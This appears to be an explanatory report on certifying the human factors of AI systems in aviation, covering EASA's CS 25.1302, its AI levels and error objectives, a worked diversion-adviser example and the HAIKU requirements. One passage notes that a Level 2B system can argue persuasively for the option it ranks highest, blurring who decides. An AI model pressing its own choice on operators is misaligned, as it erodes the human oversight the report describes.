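# Human-factors certification of AI systems in critical domains

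## What human-factors certification is and what AI changes

Human factors is the study and design of how people perceive, decide and act when they work with equipment. Certification is a formal finding, made or accepted by a regulator, that a system meets set requirements. Human-factors certification is the part of certification that concerns the people who use the system. The organisation seeking approval (the applicant) has to show that pilots, air traffic controllers, radiologists or other operators can do their jobs with the equipment without making dangerous mistakes, and can catch the mistakes they do make. Regulators developed these requirements for equipment whose behaviour engineers had specified in advance. AI systems that learn from data fit them less well, and specialists disagree about how much has to change.

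Suppose an aeroplane carries a forward-facing camera and a program, called a neural network, that learned from example images to detect other aircraft. A cockpit display marks each aircraft the network finds with a symbol. The network misses one, so no symbol appears. The pilot does not look out of the window, and the two aeroplanes pass dangerously close.

Three separate questions bear on this event. The first is whether the software works. Engineers can answer that without a pilot, by running the network on recorded images and counting how many aircraft it finds, at what distance and in what light. The second is whether the operator can use it, which depends on whether the pilot can read the symbols in sunlight and knows what they stand for. The third is whether the pilot and the display work together. Answering that requires testing pilots with the display and counting the aircraft they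 detect, including those the display leaves out.

A network with a high detection rate and a perfectly legible display can still work poorly with a pilot. In a hypothetical case, the network finds 95 of every 100 aircraft, and a pilot searching unaided finds 60. If the pilot keeps searching as before, and the network's misses are independent of the pilot's, both miss only 2 aircraft in 100 (0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02). If the pilot stops searching, 5 are missed, which is far fewer than the pilot would miss alone but two and a half times as many as when both search. The network might find only 50 in 100 of a type of aircraft that hardly appeared in its training images. A pilot who leaves the search to the display would then find fewer of them than a pilot with no display. The assumption of independent misses is also optimistic, since a small pale aircraft against bright cloud is hard for both a camera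 and an eye to detect.

### CS 25.1302

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) assesses large aeroplanes against certification specifications called CS-25. One paragraph, CS 25.1302, covers the equipment that the crew use from their seats on the flight deck. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* contains the 2007 wording and guidance for this paragraph, along with a neighbouring rule. Under CS 25.1302, the applicant must show that qualified crew members trained on the equipment can safely perform their tasks with it, whether each item is used alone or with the rest of the flight deck.

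Before this rule, regulators dealt with crew error piecemeal, through general requirements on a system's intended function, fatigue and concentration, and the minimum number of crew. Older paragraphs on the position and direction of controls did not cover cursor devices or on-screen menus. Authorities also accepted some designs they knew contributed to errors, on the grounds that training or procedures would compensate. EASA now considers that argument often inappropriate.

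The new rule came out of a transatlantic effort. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked an advisory committee to study how flight-deck design and certification contribute to crew error, and its human-factors working group reported in June 2004. Europe adopted the group's recommendations first, in 2006 according to the FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), although EASA's own decision has a 2007 number. The matching US rule took effect in July 2013.

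None of the companies that commented on the US proposal opposed it, but two raised doubts that still matter. Cessna called the criteria "highly subjective" and expected different offices to read them differently. The FAA replied that differences come from having no criteria at all. But in 2018 the European, US, Canadian and Brazilian authorities, working together as the Certification Authorities for Large Transport Aircraft (CATA), took up the rule because they were interpreting it differently from project to project, which supports Cessna's concern. Some applicants were examining only workload, which all four authorities agreed was not enough. Garmin, the avionics maker, said that "very few applicants have truly complied with the EASA rule", partly because most projects modify aeroplanes that are already certified, and such projects often don't have to meet the newest requirements. The same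 could be true of an AI display added to an older aeroplane, unless the authority treats it as a significant change to the flight deck.

EASA revised the wording and replaced the guidance in 2023. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2023/021/R* (2023) cites experience from recent projects and alignment with the largely identical rules for helicopters as reasons. According to the guidance in EASA's *CS-25 Amdt 28*, hesitation, doubt or trouble finding information can reveal a design problem even when the crew makes no error.

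Parts (a) to (c) of the rule aim to prevent errors that the design induces. Part (a) requires the controls and information that the tasks call for. Part (b) requires these to be clear, within reach and usable at the speed the task demands, and the crew must be able to see the effects of their actions where safety depends on it. Part (c) requires the equipment's behaviour to be "predictable and unambiguous" and the crew to be able to intervene. EASA explains that a qualified crew should be able to know what the system is doing and why, but it does not expect them to know the internal logic, much of which they don't need to see.

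Part (d) is based on the premise that good crews with good equipment will still make errors, and it requires the equipment to let them manage those errors. EASA's 2007 guidance accepts any of these ways: the crew can detect the error or recover from it; the error's effects are evident and the aeroplane can still fly on and land safely; guards, interlocks or confirmation steps discourage the error; or the system's logic prevents it from having any effect. The requirement covers errors that applicants can reasonably expect in service, based on either past errors with similar equipment or general knowledge of human performance. In the 2007 wording, it also applied only "to the extent practicable". EASA did not want so many guards on an engine shut-down control that a crew could no longer shut the engine down in time.

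Part (d) assumes a crew "acting in good faith", which excludes sabotage, violence and obvious disregard for safety. It can still cover a pilot who deliberately departs from a procedure in good faith because the procedure does not fit the controls. Part (d) also excludes errors of manual flying skill, which other parts of CS-25 address. It therefore covers entering the wrong altitude in the autopilot, but not a hard landing caused by clumsy handling of the stick or thrust levers.

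The pilot who did not look out of the window seems to fall within part (d). Relying on a display that has been right for months is not sabotage, and human-factors specialists could predict it. It is less clear which of EASA's ways of managing errors would help. A switch guard cannot make a pilot look out of the window, and an empty patch of display looks the same whether the sky is empty or the network has missed something.

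### Kinds of error and kinds of reliance

Specialists commonly sort errors using terms from the psychologist James Reason's *Human Error* (1990). In a slip, a person intends the right action but performs the wrong one. For example, a pilot means to turn the altitude knob but turns the heading knob next to it. A lapse is a failure of memory, as when a nurse pauses an infusion pump to change a line and forgets to restart it. In a mistake, the action goes as intended but the plan is wrong, as when a crew misreads which engine has failed and correctly follows the procedure to shut down the healthy one.

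Slips and mistakes need different design remedies. A confirmation prompt may catch a slip, but it does little against a mistake, because a person who believes in the plan will confirm it.

Errors also divide into omission (not doing what the situation requires) and commission (doing something wrong). Guidance from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association on predicting crew errors for CS 25.1302 and its US counterpart (GAMA, 2024) limits the certification analysis to errors of these two kinds that a qualified crew might make on the flight deck. With automated advice, the pilot who takes no avoiding action because no symbol appeared commits an error of omission. A radiologist who orders a biopsy because software marked a harmless shadow, when the image itself gave no cause for concern, commits an error of commission.

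Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, as when a pilot glances at the display, sees no symbols and concludes that the sky is clear. Complacency is a failure to monitor the automation because the operator assumes it is working, as when a pilot does not notice that the camera image froze ten minutes ago. The two often occur together, and an experimenter who records only the final decision usually cannot tell them apart. Records of where the operator looked can help.

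Over-reliance and under-reliance describe what the operator did with the output, whatever the cause. Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong and the operator could have known. If a detector misses an aircraft inside a cloud, the pilot could not have seen it by looking out, so the fault lies with the detector or with the way the airline used it. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. A radiologist who has dismissed false marks all week may also dismiss a true one. An applicant who tries to reduce over-reliance with stern warnings about the system's limits may cause under-reliance instead, so a test for only one of them can mislead. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, mentions both over-trust and under-trust as difficulties with AI. However, trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so a questionnaire score for trust may not predict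 reliance.

### EASA's AI levels

EASA classifies AI by how much authority the system has. Level 0 covers background analysis that no operator deals with directly. Barry Kirwan of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, describes each of the six categories above Level 0 in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025). The examples in the table are illustrations, not EASA's own classifications.

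| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system supports what the operator perceives or analyses | A display marks aircraft that a network has found |
| 1B | The system helps the operator to decide | Software proposes diversion airports and the pilot picks one |
| 2A | The system carries out tasks on the operator's order | Software taxis the aeroplane along a route the pilot has set |
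| 2B | The system can take the initiative and negotiate with the operator | An assistant reworks a diversion plan with the crew and carries out its share |
| 3A | The system runs the operation; a human oversees it and can intervene | A drone flies its route while a remote supervisor waits for alerts |
| 3B | The system runs everything and no human can intervene | A drone flies with nobody supervising |

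EASA covered Levels 1 and 2 in a March 2024 concept paper, which it described as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of the paper that adds Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent, and accepted comments until 12 August.

Kirwan reports the argument that AI is more automation of a familiar kind until somewhere between Levels 2A and 2B, where the system starts to act on its own initiative. This is plausible as a statement about authority but less convincing as a guide to where operators will be misled, because a system with no authority can still shape where the pilot looks. The missed aircraft is a Level 1A case, in which the system decides nothing, and for Level 1A EASA adds no special human-factors guidance to the existing rules.

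### What is different about learned systems

According to Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, ordinary software does exactly what its programmers specified, given stable inputs, and a software analyst can explain the result. A learned system gets its behaviour from data. To build a network that recognises aircraft, developers choose examples and a training method instead of writing a rule for what an aircraft looks like. EASA treats the model's behaviour as inseparable from the data and the learning process, and warns that performance may change with the operating context, data quality or model updates. A system can therefore be excellent over the airports in its training images and poor over a snow-covered one, with no difference in the equipment that the operator could see.

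Such a system can also fail without warning. Designers can usually make a conventional instrument show a flag or an alert when it loses power or signal. When a network misses an aircraft, however, the camera, computer and software are all working normally, so there is no malfunction to trigger an alert.

Some existing traffic displays also miss aircraft without warning. Those that depend on transponders, the radio units with which aircraft reply to interrogation, show nothing for an aircraft without a working one. Pilots can easily learn that limit and allow for it. It is much harder to tell them, briefly and reliably, which aircraft a neural network will miss. This poses a difficulty under part (c) of CS 25.1302, since EASA expects crews to know enough about how the system behaves in foreseeable circumstances to operate it safely.

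The outputs are little help in spotting errors either. A detection network commonly scores each object it finds, and the display shows a symbol when the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the developers. A wrong detection can score as high as a right one, and both get the same symbol. Designers could show the score, but it helps only if it tracks the real chance of error, and an aircraft the network missed has no score.

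How much this differs from the past is debatable, because predictability was already a problem before machine learning. In 2007 EASA was concerned about automation whose logic and mode changes crews did not understand, and it linked such designs to incidents and accidents. Kirwan recalls that "glass cockpits", which replaced dials with screens, at first brought a run of accidents in which automation played a part. The remedy used to be to make the logic clearer and display it better, but a learned system may have no compact logic to display.

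Regulators, researchers and operators have responded in four main ways. EASA wants to keep existing rules such as CS 25.1302 and add objectives for AI, including some for managing operators' errors and the system's failures. Human-factors researchers such as Kirwan think the requirements should cover more. Kirwan's own set has 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. Pilots' associations care most about keeping humans in charge of decisions, which is close to the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires in safety-critical fields. Specialists in medicine and nuclear power have put more weight on testing the operator and system together and judging them by their joint performance.

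## Extending existing aviation rules: EASA's objectives for error and failure management

EASA wants to keep rules such as CS 25.1302 and add objectives where AI changes the operator's job. The case for this depends largely on the existing rule being broad. CS 25.1302 names no technology, so an applicant who installs software that recommends diversion airports already has to consider what happens when the crew accepts a bad recommendation, and EASA needs no new legal power to ask about it.

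A separate human-factors regime for AI would also split the assessment of work that pilots do as a single task. Suppose a pilot reads a list of airports ranked by a neural network, then types the chosen one into a conventional flight management computer. If one team assessed the list under AI rules and another assessed the keyboard under CS-25, both could miss an error that began with a misread ranking and ended as a wrong entry. Separate rules for alerts could also put two colour codes in one cockpit, which crews could hardly work with. In its 2024 concept paper, Issue 2, EASA tells applicants to fit the colours and tones of AI alerts to existing rules, including the one that governs the use of red.

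On this view, new material is needed only where the job is new. When EASA consulted on the concept paper, it said that Level 2 systems, which decide or act under an operator's oversight, trigger "the need for novel human factors guidance". EASA can use that guidance in an individual project without waiting for legislation, by raising the concept paper's objectives through a Certification Review Item, a document in which the authority and the applicant settle a point that the published rules leave open.

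EASA's approach assumes that the existing one works for ordinary equipment, which is only partly true. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, GAMA's human-factors working group reviewed the published recommendations and knew of no industry guidance on how to analyse flight-crew errors, even though applicants already had to address them. The group then wrote *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), which appeared eleven years after the US version of the rule took effect. EASA's approach also assumes that methods developed for switches and displays can find the errors that AI introduces.

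### The errors EASA expects

EASA lists six ways in which AI could lead to new errors, starting with over-reliance. As AI systems become more reliable and more common, EASA expects operators to depend on them without fully understanding their limits, which makes an error more likely when a system fails. A system may also draw on more data than the operator can take in, leaving the operator unable to judge its conclusion. Biased or narrow training data can produce bad decisions. Systems may fail in ways that no one has trained for, including one failure that sets off others. New ways of interacting, such as speech, create new misunderstandings. Finally, an operator who cannot see how the system reached its output has less to check it against. EASA gives no error rates for any of these, so they are best read as informed expectations.

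It also covers the usual types of error. Errors of commission should become more likely as systems move from Level 1B to 2A and then 2B, because operators may accept a plausible output without examining it. Errors of omission arise when the operator wrongly thinks a task belongs to the system. For example, a crew might assume that the software has notified air traffic control of a diversion. This account does not quite fit the pilot who stops looking out of the window, because that pilot may know that looking out is still part of the job. Lapses may occur when the operator believes the AI "has it covered" and forgets to look something up. Mistakes may increase if operators misapply a recommendation or ignore other relevant information.

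EASA also expects slips to matter more, since operators will have more outputs to acknowledge and approve. EASA writes in its concept paper that CS 25.1302 does not cover slips, but the rule excludes only skill errors in flying the aeroplane manually. GAMA counts operating the wrong one of two similar, adjacent controls among the errors an applicant should expect. The narrower exclusion makes more sense for AI, because a slip such as pressing the wrong "accept" button at Level 2A could send the aeroplane to the wrong airport.

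### Objectives for operators' errors

Issue 2 sets nine objectives for managing errors and failures. For most of them, EASA adds an "anticipated" means of compliance, which is an early indication of what it might accept.

| Objective | Concerns | What the applicant should design for | Anticipated means of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HF-26 | Operator's errors | Fewer errors caused by the design | User-centred design, error analysis, user testing |
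| HF-27 | Errors in the joint work of operator and AI | Fewer errors of human-AI resource management | Clear division of tasks, revised procedures, user trials |
| HF-28 | Operator's errors | Tolerance of errors | Input checks, prompts to re-enter data, error logs |
| HF-29 | Operator's errors | Opportunities to detect errors | Read-back, error messages, flags for missing actions |
| HF-30 | Operator's errors | Efficient means of telling the operator about a detected error | None given |
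| HF-31 | System failures | Diagnosis, and relevant information for the operator | Alerts that give the failure's nature, cause and effects |
| HF-32 | System failures | A proposed solution | Backup systems, manual procedures, instructions |
| HF-33 | System failures | Help in carrying out the solution | The system acts once the operator confirms |
| HF-34 | System failures | Telling the operator that the system logs its failures | None given |

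EASA relies on learning assurance, the part of the concept paper on the model's data, training and verification, to reduce how often the AI is wrong. None of these objectives has that purpose.

HF-26 concerns errors caused by poor design. One of EASA's examples is an interface that makes the operator read a value in one field, remember it and type it into another. Applicants should find out what users need, keep layouts and terms consistent, give immediate feedback, predict common errors and design them out, and test with as broad a range of likely users as possible. EASA wants at least data scientists, domain experts, ethicists and user-experience designers to work together on the design. Surprisingly, this list has no human-factors specialist, whereas GAMA makes one the main author of an error analysis, working with pilots, system designers and safety engineers.

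HF-27 introduces the least familiar idea. Airlines already train their crews in crew resource management, which means making effective use of all available equipment, procedures and people. It covers communication, awareness of the situation, decisions and teamwork. By analogy, EASA proposes human-AI resource management for crews in which one of the "team members" is software, and gives examples of what can go wrong:

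- The operator departs from the agreed division of tasks, so that neither side does a task or both do. The applicant should make clear exactly which tasks belong to the system and which to the operator.
- Teamwork breaks down through poor communication, lack of trust or badly defined tasks. For this EASA refers applicants to its guidance under HF-25, which actually deals with switching between speech, screens and other channels. This is presumably a numbering slip.
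- Cross-checking becomes incomplete. If AI replaces one of two people, the procedures should be at least as effective as they were with two humans.
- The system and the operator have different pictures of the situation. The applicant should show in user trials that the two match.
- It becomes unclear who decides. At Level 2B the system can argue for the outcome it ranks highest.

The cross-checking requirement is the closest the nine objectives come to a benchmark, although EASA does not define how to measure effectiveness. It is useful for the pilot and the AI adviser to understand the situation in the same way, but their agreement is weak evidence against over-reliance. If the adviser wrongly treats a runway as dry and the pilot accepts this, they will agree and both be wrong. EASA also describes the problem with decisions but gives the applicant nothing to do about it. A system that can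 argue well for a bad option needs some safeguard, and the operator's formal right to refuse may not be enough.

Under HF-28, the system should keep working as intended when the operator makes an error. For example, it might reject letters where it needs a number, explain the problem and ask for the value again. HF-29 requires opportunities to detect the error, such as the system reading an entry back before acting on it. The operator should then be able to correct the error, by a different method of entry if they prefer, and see that the correction has worked. EASA also gives an example of an omission. An aeroplane enters the busy airspace around an airport, where crews normally change radio frequency, but this crew does not. The system can point out the missing change. Conventional warnings already do this for a few fixed cases, such as landing gear left up before landing. A learned system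 could perhaps improve error management by detecting many more.

Nearly all of these methods deal with what the operator enters or forgets to enter, whereas over-reliance concerns what the operator accepts from the system. When a pilot accepts a bad recommendation, the entry has the right format and timing and matches what the software proposed, so an input check will pass it.

EASA lists over-reliance first among its causes, but none of the objectives from HF-26 to HF-34 sets a measure or a pass mark for it. An applicant could devise a measure by putting crews in a simulator, having the adviser recommend an unsuitable airport on some flights, making the correct information available on another page, and counting the crews who accept the recommendation.

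One reason for this caution is that CS 25.1302 sets no permitted error rate. GAMA, following the US and European guidance, also tells applicants to assume that no validated method can reliably predict the probability of crew errors. A numerical pass mark might also tempt applicants to choose easy scenarios. Still, counting what crews do in a defined test is much easier than predicting what all crews will do in service. Without a count, two authorities could examine the same adviser and reach opposite findings, which is what Cessna feared when the US proposed its version of CS 25.1302.

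### Objectives for system failures

Under HF-31, the system should diagnose a failure and tell the operator what went wrong, why, and how it affects the output. Under HF-32, it should also propose a solution, such as a backup system, a manual procedure or another source of information, with clear instructions. EASA also thinks operators need to know when normal service will resume and where to get support. This information is more useful in a control centre with technicians on duty than in a cockpit ten minutes from landing, where the crew mainly needs to know whether to stop using the system. Under HF-33, the system proposes a remedy and carries it out once the operator confirms it.

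This sequence works well when the system can observe the fault. A diversion adviser that has lost its weather feed can report the loss and tell the crew to get the weather by radio. The sequence works badly when the model itself is wrong, as with the missed aircraft, because nothing has malfunctioned. An adviser that could detect its error in ranking an icy runway first would presumably have ranked the airports differently, so the diagnosis has to come from outside the model.

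A separate part of EASA's concept paper covers safety risk mitigation, because developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough. One form of mitigation is to monitor the model's output in real time, disable the AI when the output is unacceptable, and recover with a traditional backup. The need for mitigation grows with the AI level and with how critical the function is. EASA restricts it to the risk that remains when an applicant can only partly meet the objectives for learning assurance and explainability. Applicants cannot use it to make up for a poor safety assessment.

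A monitor is more useful when a simple program can recognise a wrong output. For example, a program can easily compare the length of a recommended runway with the landing distance the aeroplane needs. Checking a camera display for aircraft that the network has missed is much harder, because the monitor would have to detect the aircraft itself.

EASA's objectives may not cover a wrong output from a working model. Learning assurance makes such outputs rarer but does not eliminate them. The failure objectives help if something can diagnose the wrong output, and the error objectives mostly concern the operator's own inputs. In the cockpit, EASA can still rely on CS 25.1302 and the methods applicants use to comply with it, so it matters how well those methods handle such outputs.

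### A worked example: an AI diversion adviser

GAMA's method is a structured way to predict errors on paper. Unlike testing alone, it can cover errors too rare to appear in a simulator session, and it avoids prompting pilots to make errors on purpose, which can distort a test. GAMA still expects some projects to need simulator or flight tests with several pilots to confirm that the analysis has missed nothing.

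The adviser in this example is hypothetical, but similar products exist. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that one finalist in a competition at EASA's September 2026 AI conference was FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Kairós says the pilot "remains the decision-maker".

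Suppose a two-pilot airliner is in cruise when fog closes its destination. A Level 1B AI system ranks the airports within reach. Its network was trained on past diversions, few of them in winter, and gives too little weight to reports of ice. It ranks Airport A first, but A's runway is 2,200 metres long and the aeroplane needs 2,600 metres to land and stop on ice. The captain accepts A without opening the weather page, one screen away, which contains the ice report.

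Before the four steps begin, the team states its assumptions and breaks the crew's work into tasks. Following GAMA's method, the team assumes that the pilots are qualified, trained, healthy and rested, but still make errors. Here the tasks might be to read the ranking, check the weather and runway at the preferred airport, choose an airport, enter it in the flight management computer and tell air traffic control.

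In the first step, the team identifies errors by comparing each task with a published list of error types. One example list from GAMA has eleven entries, including failing to do a task, doing it too late, doing the wrong task and misreading information. The captain has failed to do the task "check the weather and runway". The team therefore finds the over-reliance, but only because it listed that check as a task. If the team had instead listed "select an airport from the ranking", the captain would have performed the task correctly and the worksheet would show no error. GAMA says the analysis should cover mental tasks as well as physical ones, but it leaves the team to decide how finely to divide them. For an AI adviser, that decision can determine whether the team finds over-reliance.

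In step 2, the team describes the error without mitigations, following the event to its end and assuming that no equipment prevents or corrects it. In the example, the crew flies to A, lands on ice and runs off the end of the runway at speed. GAMA recommends the severity scale that engineers already use for equipment failures: No Safety Effect, Minor, Major, Hazardous and Catastrophic. Catastrophic includes loss of the aeroplane or multiple deaths, and a fast overrun could cause either.

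The third step is to identify the mitigations. Some stop the error from having an effect. For example, the software could refuse to list any airport whose runway is too short for the conditions. Others help the crew notice and correct the error, as a separate landing-distance calculator or the other pilot could. Others let the crew manage the consequences when they can no longer undo the error. GAMA lets all of these reduce the severity rating, provided the mitigation will be available, the crew or the automation will use it in time, and it leads to the better outcome.

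GAMA does not reduce the rating for measures that only make an error less likely, such as confirmation steps and switch guards. These measures are good design, but the outcome is just as bad if the error still occurs.

**Step 4: describe the error with mitigations and decide whether it is acceptable.** For an error in normal conditions, GAMA accepts a rating of Major or lower, which it links to continued safe flight and landing. The result for the adviser varies with details of the design that may look minor:

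| Design | After the captain accepts A | Severity | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew enters the latest runway report in a separate calculator before leaving cruise | The calculator shows a shortfall of 400 metres and the crew chooses another airport | Minor or Major | Yes |
| The adviser fills in the runway condition automatically, and wrongly, as dry | The calculator shows enough runway and the crew lands at A | Catastrophic | No |
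| The software asks "Confirm diversion to A?" and there is no other check | The captain confirms and the crew lands at A | Catastrophic | No, unless the error is not reasonably expected in service |

The automatic entry in the second design saves the crew some typing and probably prevents a few slips, but it also removes the independence that made the calculator useful. GAMA accepts one pilot's check on the other as a mitigation, but this safeguard is doubtful for a similar reason, since two pilots reading the same ranking may both believe it. A calculation that reveals the shortfall just before landing is also much less useful if the crew no longer has the fuel to reach another airport.

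If no practicable mitigation brings the rating down to Major, the applicant may argue that the measures against the error have made it too unlikely to be "reasonably expected in service". That argument would be difficult to make for a diversion adviser, because time pressure, complex automation, the need to monitor it, and expectation bias could all affect the crew, and GAMA lists each of these as making errors more likely.

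The example also shows two difficulties that are less common with conventional equipment. The first is that GAMA recommends assessing one crew error at a time, but over-reliance may affect several checks at once, because a crew that trusts the adviser may also skip or rush the calculation. The second is how to classify the wrong ranking. If the applicant treats it as normal operation of the adviser, GAMA's limit of Major applies. If the applicant treats it as a failure condition, as safety engineers often do with misleading information, the captain's acceptance becomes an error in response to a failure. GAMA does not recommend an acceptable severity for such errors, because the failure already has its own severity. The applicant would instead have to show that the system gives the crew the information they need to take timely corrective action.

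With these points settled in advance, the existing method works fairly well. It separates the safe design from the unsafe ones and shows why a confirmation prompt is not enough. It cannot establish whether crews will actually open the calculator, which for a new kind of system can only be determined by observation. This supports EASA's view that applicants can adapt existing methods, provided the authority insists on listing the operator's checks as tasks and testing whether operators perform them.

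### The gap in air traffic management

In the cockpit, EASA's AI objectives add to CS 25.1302, which already requires applicants to deal with operators' errors. Air traffic management has no counterpart to CS 25.1302, and EASA acknowledges that no rule there requires equipment design to account for human factors.

Controllers are still considered under Regulation 2017/373, which requires an organisation that provides air traffic services to assess the safety of changes to its system, including people and procedures as well as equipment. SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, also has its own process for assuring human performance. But the legal duty falls on the service provider, which may be buying a product whose design the manufacturer has largely fixed. If a controller's display makes a certain error likely, the provider can change the training and procedures more easily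 than the display, but EASA now often rejects that remedy on the flight deck.

The gap matters because controllers are likely users of AI. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by David Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, lists the detection and resolution of conflicts between aircraft among the concrete uses. If a tool recommends a turn that keeps two aircraft apart but overlooks a third, a controller who accepts the turn makes much the same error as the captain who accepts the icy runway. The manufacturer of the captain's adviser has to show how the equipment helps the crew manage the error, but only an objective such as HF-29 would cover the controller's tool, and the concept paper is not binding.

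EASA may close the gap through its current rulemaking. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the regulations it intends to amend, including those on air traffic services, controllers' licences, ground equipment and the organisations that design such equipment. If the new requirements include human factors for these areas, AI tools could face stricter human-factors rules than the conventional tools controllers use alongside them. That would be awkward for an approach whose main attraction is continuity. Introducing a general rule for air traffic equipment and then adding to it for AI would be more consistent.

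The United States has taken a different approach. *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, 2025), written for the FAA, covers AI in air traffic control, traffic flow management and equipment maintenance. Its topics include alerts, support for diagnosing faults, and recommended plans for resolving conflicts. The FAA runs most of the country's air traffic services itself, so it can include such guidance in its purchasing requirements. Europe has many service providers, so a common legal requirement would probably make more difference there.

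### The rules since Issue 2

EASA is now writing rules based on Issue 2 of the concept paper and, according to the terms of reference, has divided the work into four parts. It will first write a framework that responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, then general means of compliance and guidance. After that it will adapt the rules for the areas of aviation that the Act identifies, and finally the rules for other areas, such as aerodromes.

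The first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, came out on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a new set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace, a news site, reported that the proposal applies to Levels 1 and 2 and covers human factors, AI assurance and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026. According to Ryan, EASA had not yet published its responses in September.

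The proposal goes beyond extending existing paragraphs by introducing a new "horizontal" framework, meaning one that applies to every sector of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, EASA called this the most significant change. Much of the case for EASA's approach depends on a second proposal, still to come, that is to link the framework to existing aviation rules. An applicant cannot yet tell whether the limits in CS 25.1302, such as "to the extent practicable", will also apply to a general AI objective on operators' errors, or which text will prevail if the two differ.

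Two restrictions in the first proposal should make the human-factors work easier. Halldale quotes EASA as saying that it will initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be and will not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Developers will have to retrain a model offline and introduce the new version as a controlled change. A diversion adviser, for example, will then behave the same way until its next approved update, so crew training and simulator test evidence will remain relevant until then. If the adviser learned from each flight, both could be out of date within weeks.

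Waller's presentation, which invites readers to help shape NPA 2025-07, shows that EASA has also moved over-reliance from the ethics objectives to human factors. This is sensible because human-factors specialists are used to watching operators and recording what they do, while an ethics assessment tends to focus on whether an applicant has thought about a risk. The slides do not mention a measure or pass mark for over-reliance.

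In its 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that a workable human role includes training, responsibility, alerts, the ability to override the system, and recovery. It suggests that authorities ask whether the role an applicant expects of the human is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. For the diversion adviser, they would ask whether a busy crew with limited fuel can be counted on to check every recommendation, which goes further than asking whether the ice report was available in the cockpit.

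In the proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, of June 2026, EASA adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards) and symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and knowledge). The error and failure objectives will be hardest to apply to Level 3 systems, because HF-30 to HF-33 all depend on an operator who receives a message, considers a solution or confirms an action. If the operator is supervising remotely, the message has to reach them in time over a data link. If there is no operator, someone has to decide in advance what the system does instead, and part of the error management moves from the cockpit to the people who design and maintain the system.

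As of early December 2026, EASA's consultation page still listed the document as "Proposed Issue 3". Unmanned Airspace had reported that the second rule proposal would follow in 2026, but it had not been published as of September and does not seem to have appeared since.

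## Widening the requirements: what human-factors researchers propose

Suppose the diversion adviser passes every check that EASA has proposed, and an airline puts it into service. The airline then closes the ground desk that used to help crews choose an airport. A few years later, its newest first officers have never chosen a diversion airport without the software, and its captains have noticed that investigators question anyone who rejects the advice. The equipment hasn't changed since approval, but crews are now less likely to catch a bad recommendation. CS 25.1302 covers flight-deck equipment, and the manufacturer that must comply with it controls none of these changes.

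Kirwan is one of the human-factors researchers who want wider requirements. In *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, he argues that an organisation's practices and its staff's competence and well-being affect both whether people accept AI and whether they detect its errors. Today's pilots can compare an AI system's advice with their own experience of working without one, but future pilots may have no such experience. Kirwan also describes a legal double bind. After an accident, a court may ask a pilot who followed faulty advice why they did not recognise the fault, or ask a pilot who rejected the advice why they did not follow it. Depending on which outcome pilots fear more, they could rely on the AI too much or too little, and a better display would not solve either problem.

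In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues point out that the US counterparts of CS 25.1302 treat the aircraft as a tool of the pilots, who are responsible for operating it safely. When software takes over some tasks, one party may have the authority to do a task while another remains responsible for the result. The responsible party then has to monitor the other.

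NASA-funded researchers at Penn State simulated such monitoring in a day of small-drone deliveries, with five electric drones making 60 flights. One drone had a degraded battery that would eventually leave it without enough energy to finish a flight. No form of monitoring detected the fault perfectly, and accuracy depended heavily on who held which information and when the checks took place. Monitoring also added to everyone's workload. The agents were computer models, so boredom and misplaced trust probably do not explain the misses. If the division of roles can cause missed faults on its own, improving each person's screen will not be enough.

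In *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues reviewed the standard tools of safety engineering for air traffic systems. A fault tree traces an accident back to combinations of failures, and a failure mode and effects analysis works forward from the failure of each component. Both deal poorly with dependencies and with situations that change over time, so Lanzi and colleagues consider them unsuitable for analysing human performance or procedures.

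The timing of human-factors work also matters. Kirwan warns that if a project brings in human factors only at the end, training is the only significant thing left to change, and training people to operate a poorly designed system is a poor strategy. EASA now takes much the same view about the flight deck.

EASA could reply that it regulates licences and airlines separately, so its equipment rules do not have to cover training or staffing. That is a fair answer about legal powers, but it is less help to a design team that has to decide early whether its system will remove someone's job, because training and staffing plans usually come much later.

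### The HAIKU requirements

HAIKU, an EU-funded research project, has built prototype AI assistants for pilots, tower controllers and airports. Kirwan compiled the project's requirements from seven decades of human-factors research, existing guidance from EASA and SESAR, and the EU AI Act. Kirwan counts 165 requirements, although the counts for the eight areas add up to 167. Only 51 overlap with EASA's guidance on AI.

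| Area | Requirements | Examples of what the design team considers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Whether licensed pilots or controllers take part in design and hazard analysis |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | Who is in charge, who switches tasks between human and AI, and whether the human can refuse a task |
| Sense-making | 44 | Whether the human can see the AI's picture of the situation, its trade-offs and the data it left out |
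| Communication | 21 | How to avoid misunderstandings in speech, and whether users know the limits of the system's language |
| Teamworking | 11 | Whether enough skilled people remain to recover the situation if the AI fails |
| Errors and failure management | 13 | Whether people can verify the AI's results and take over safely |
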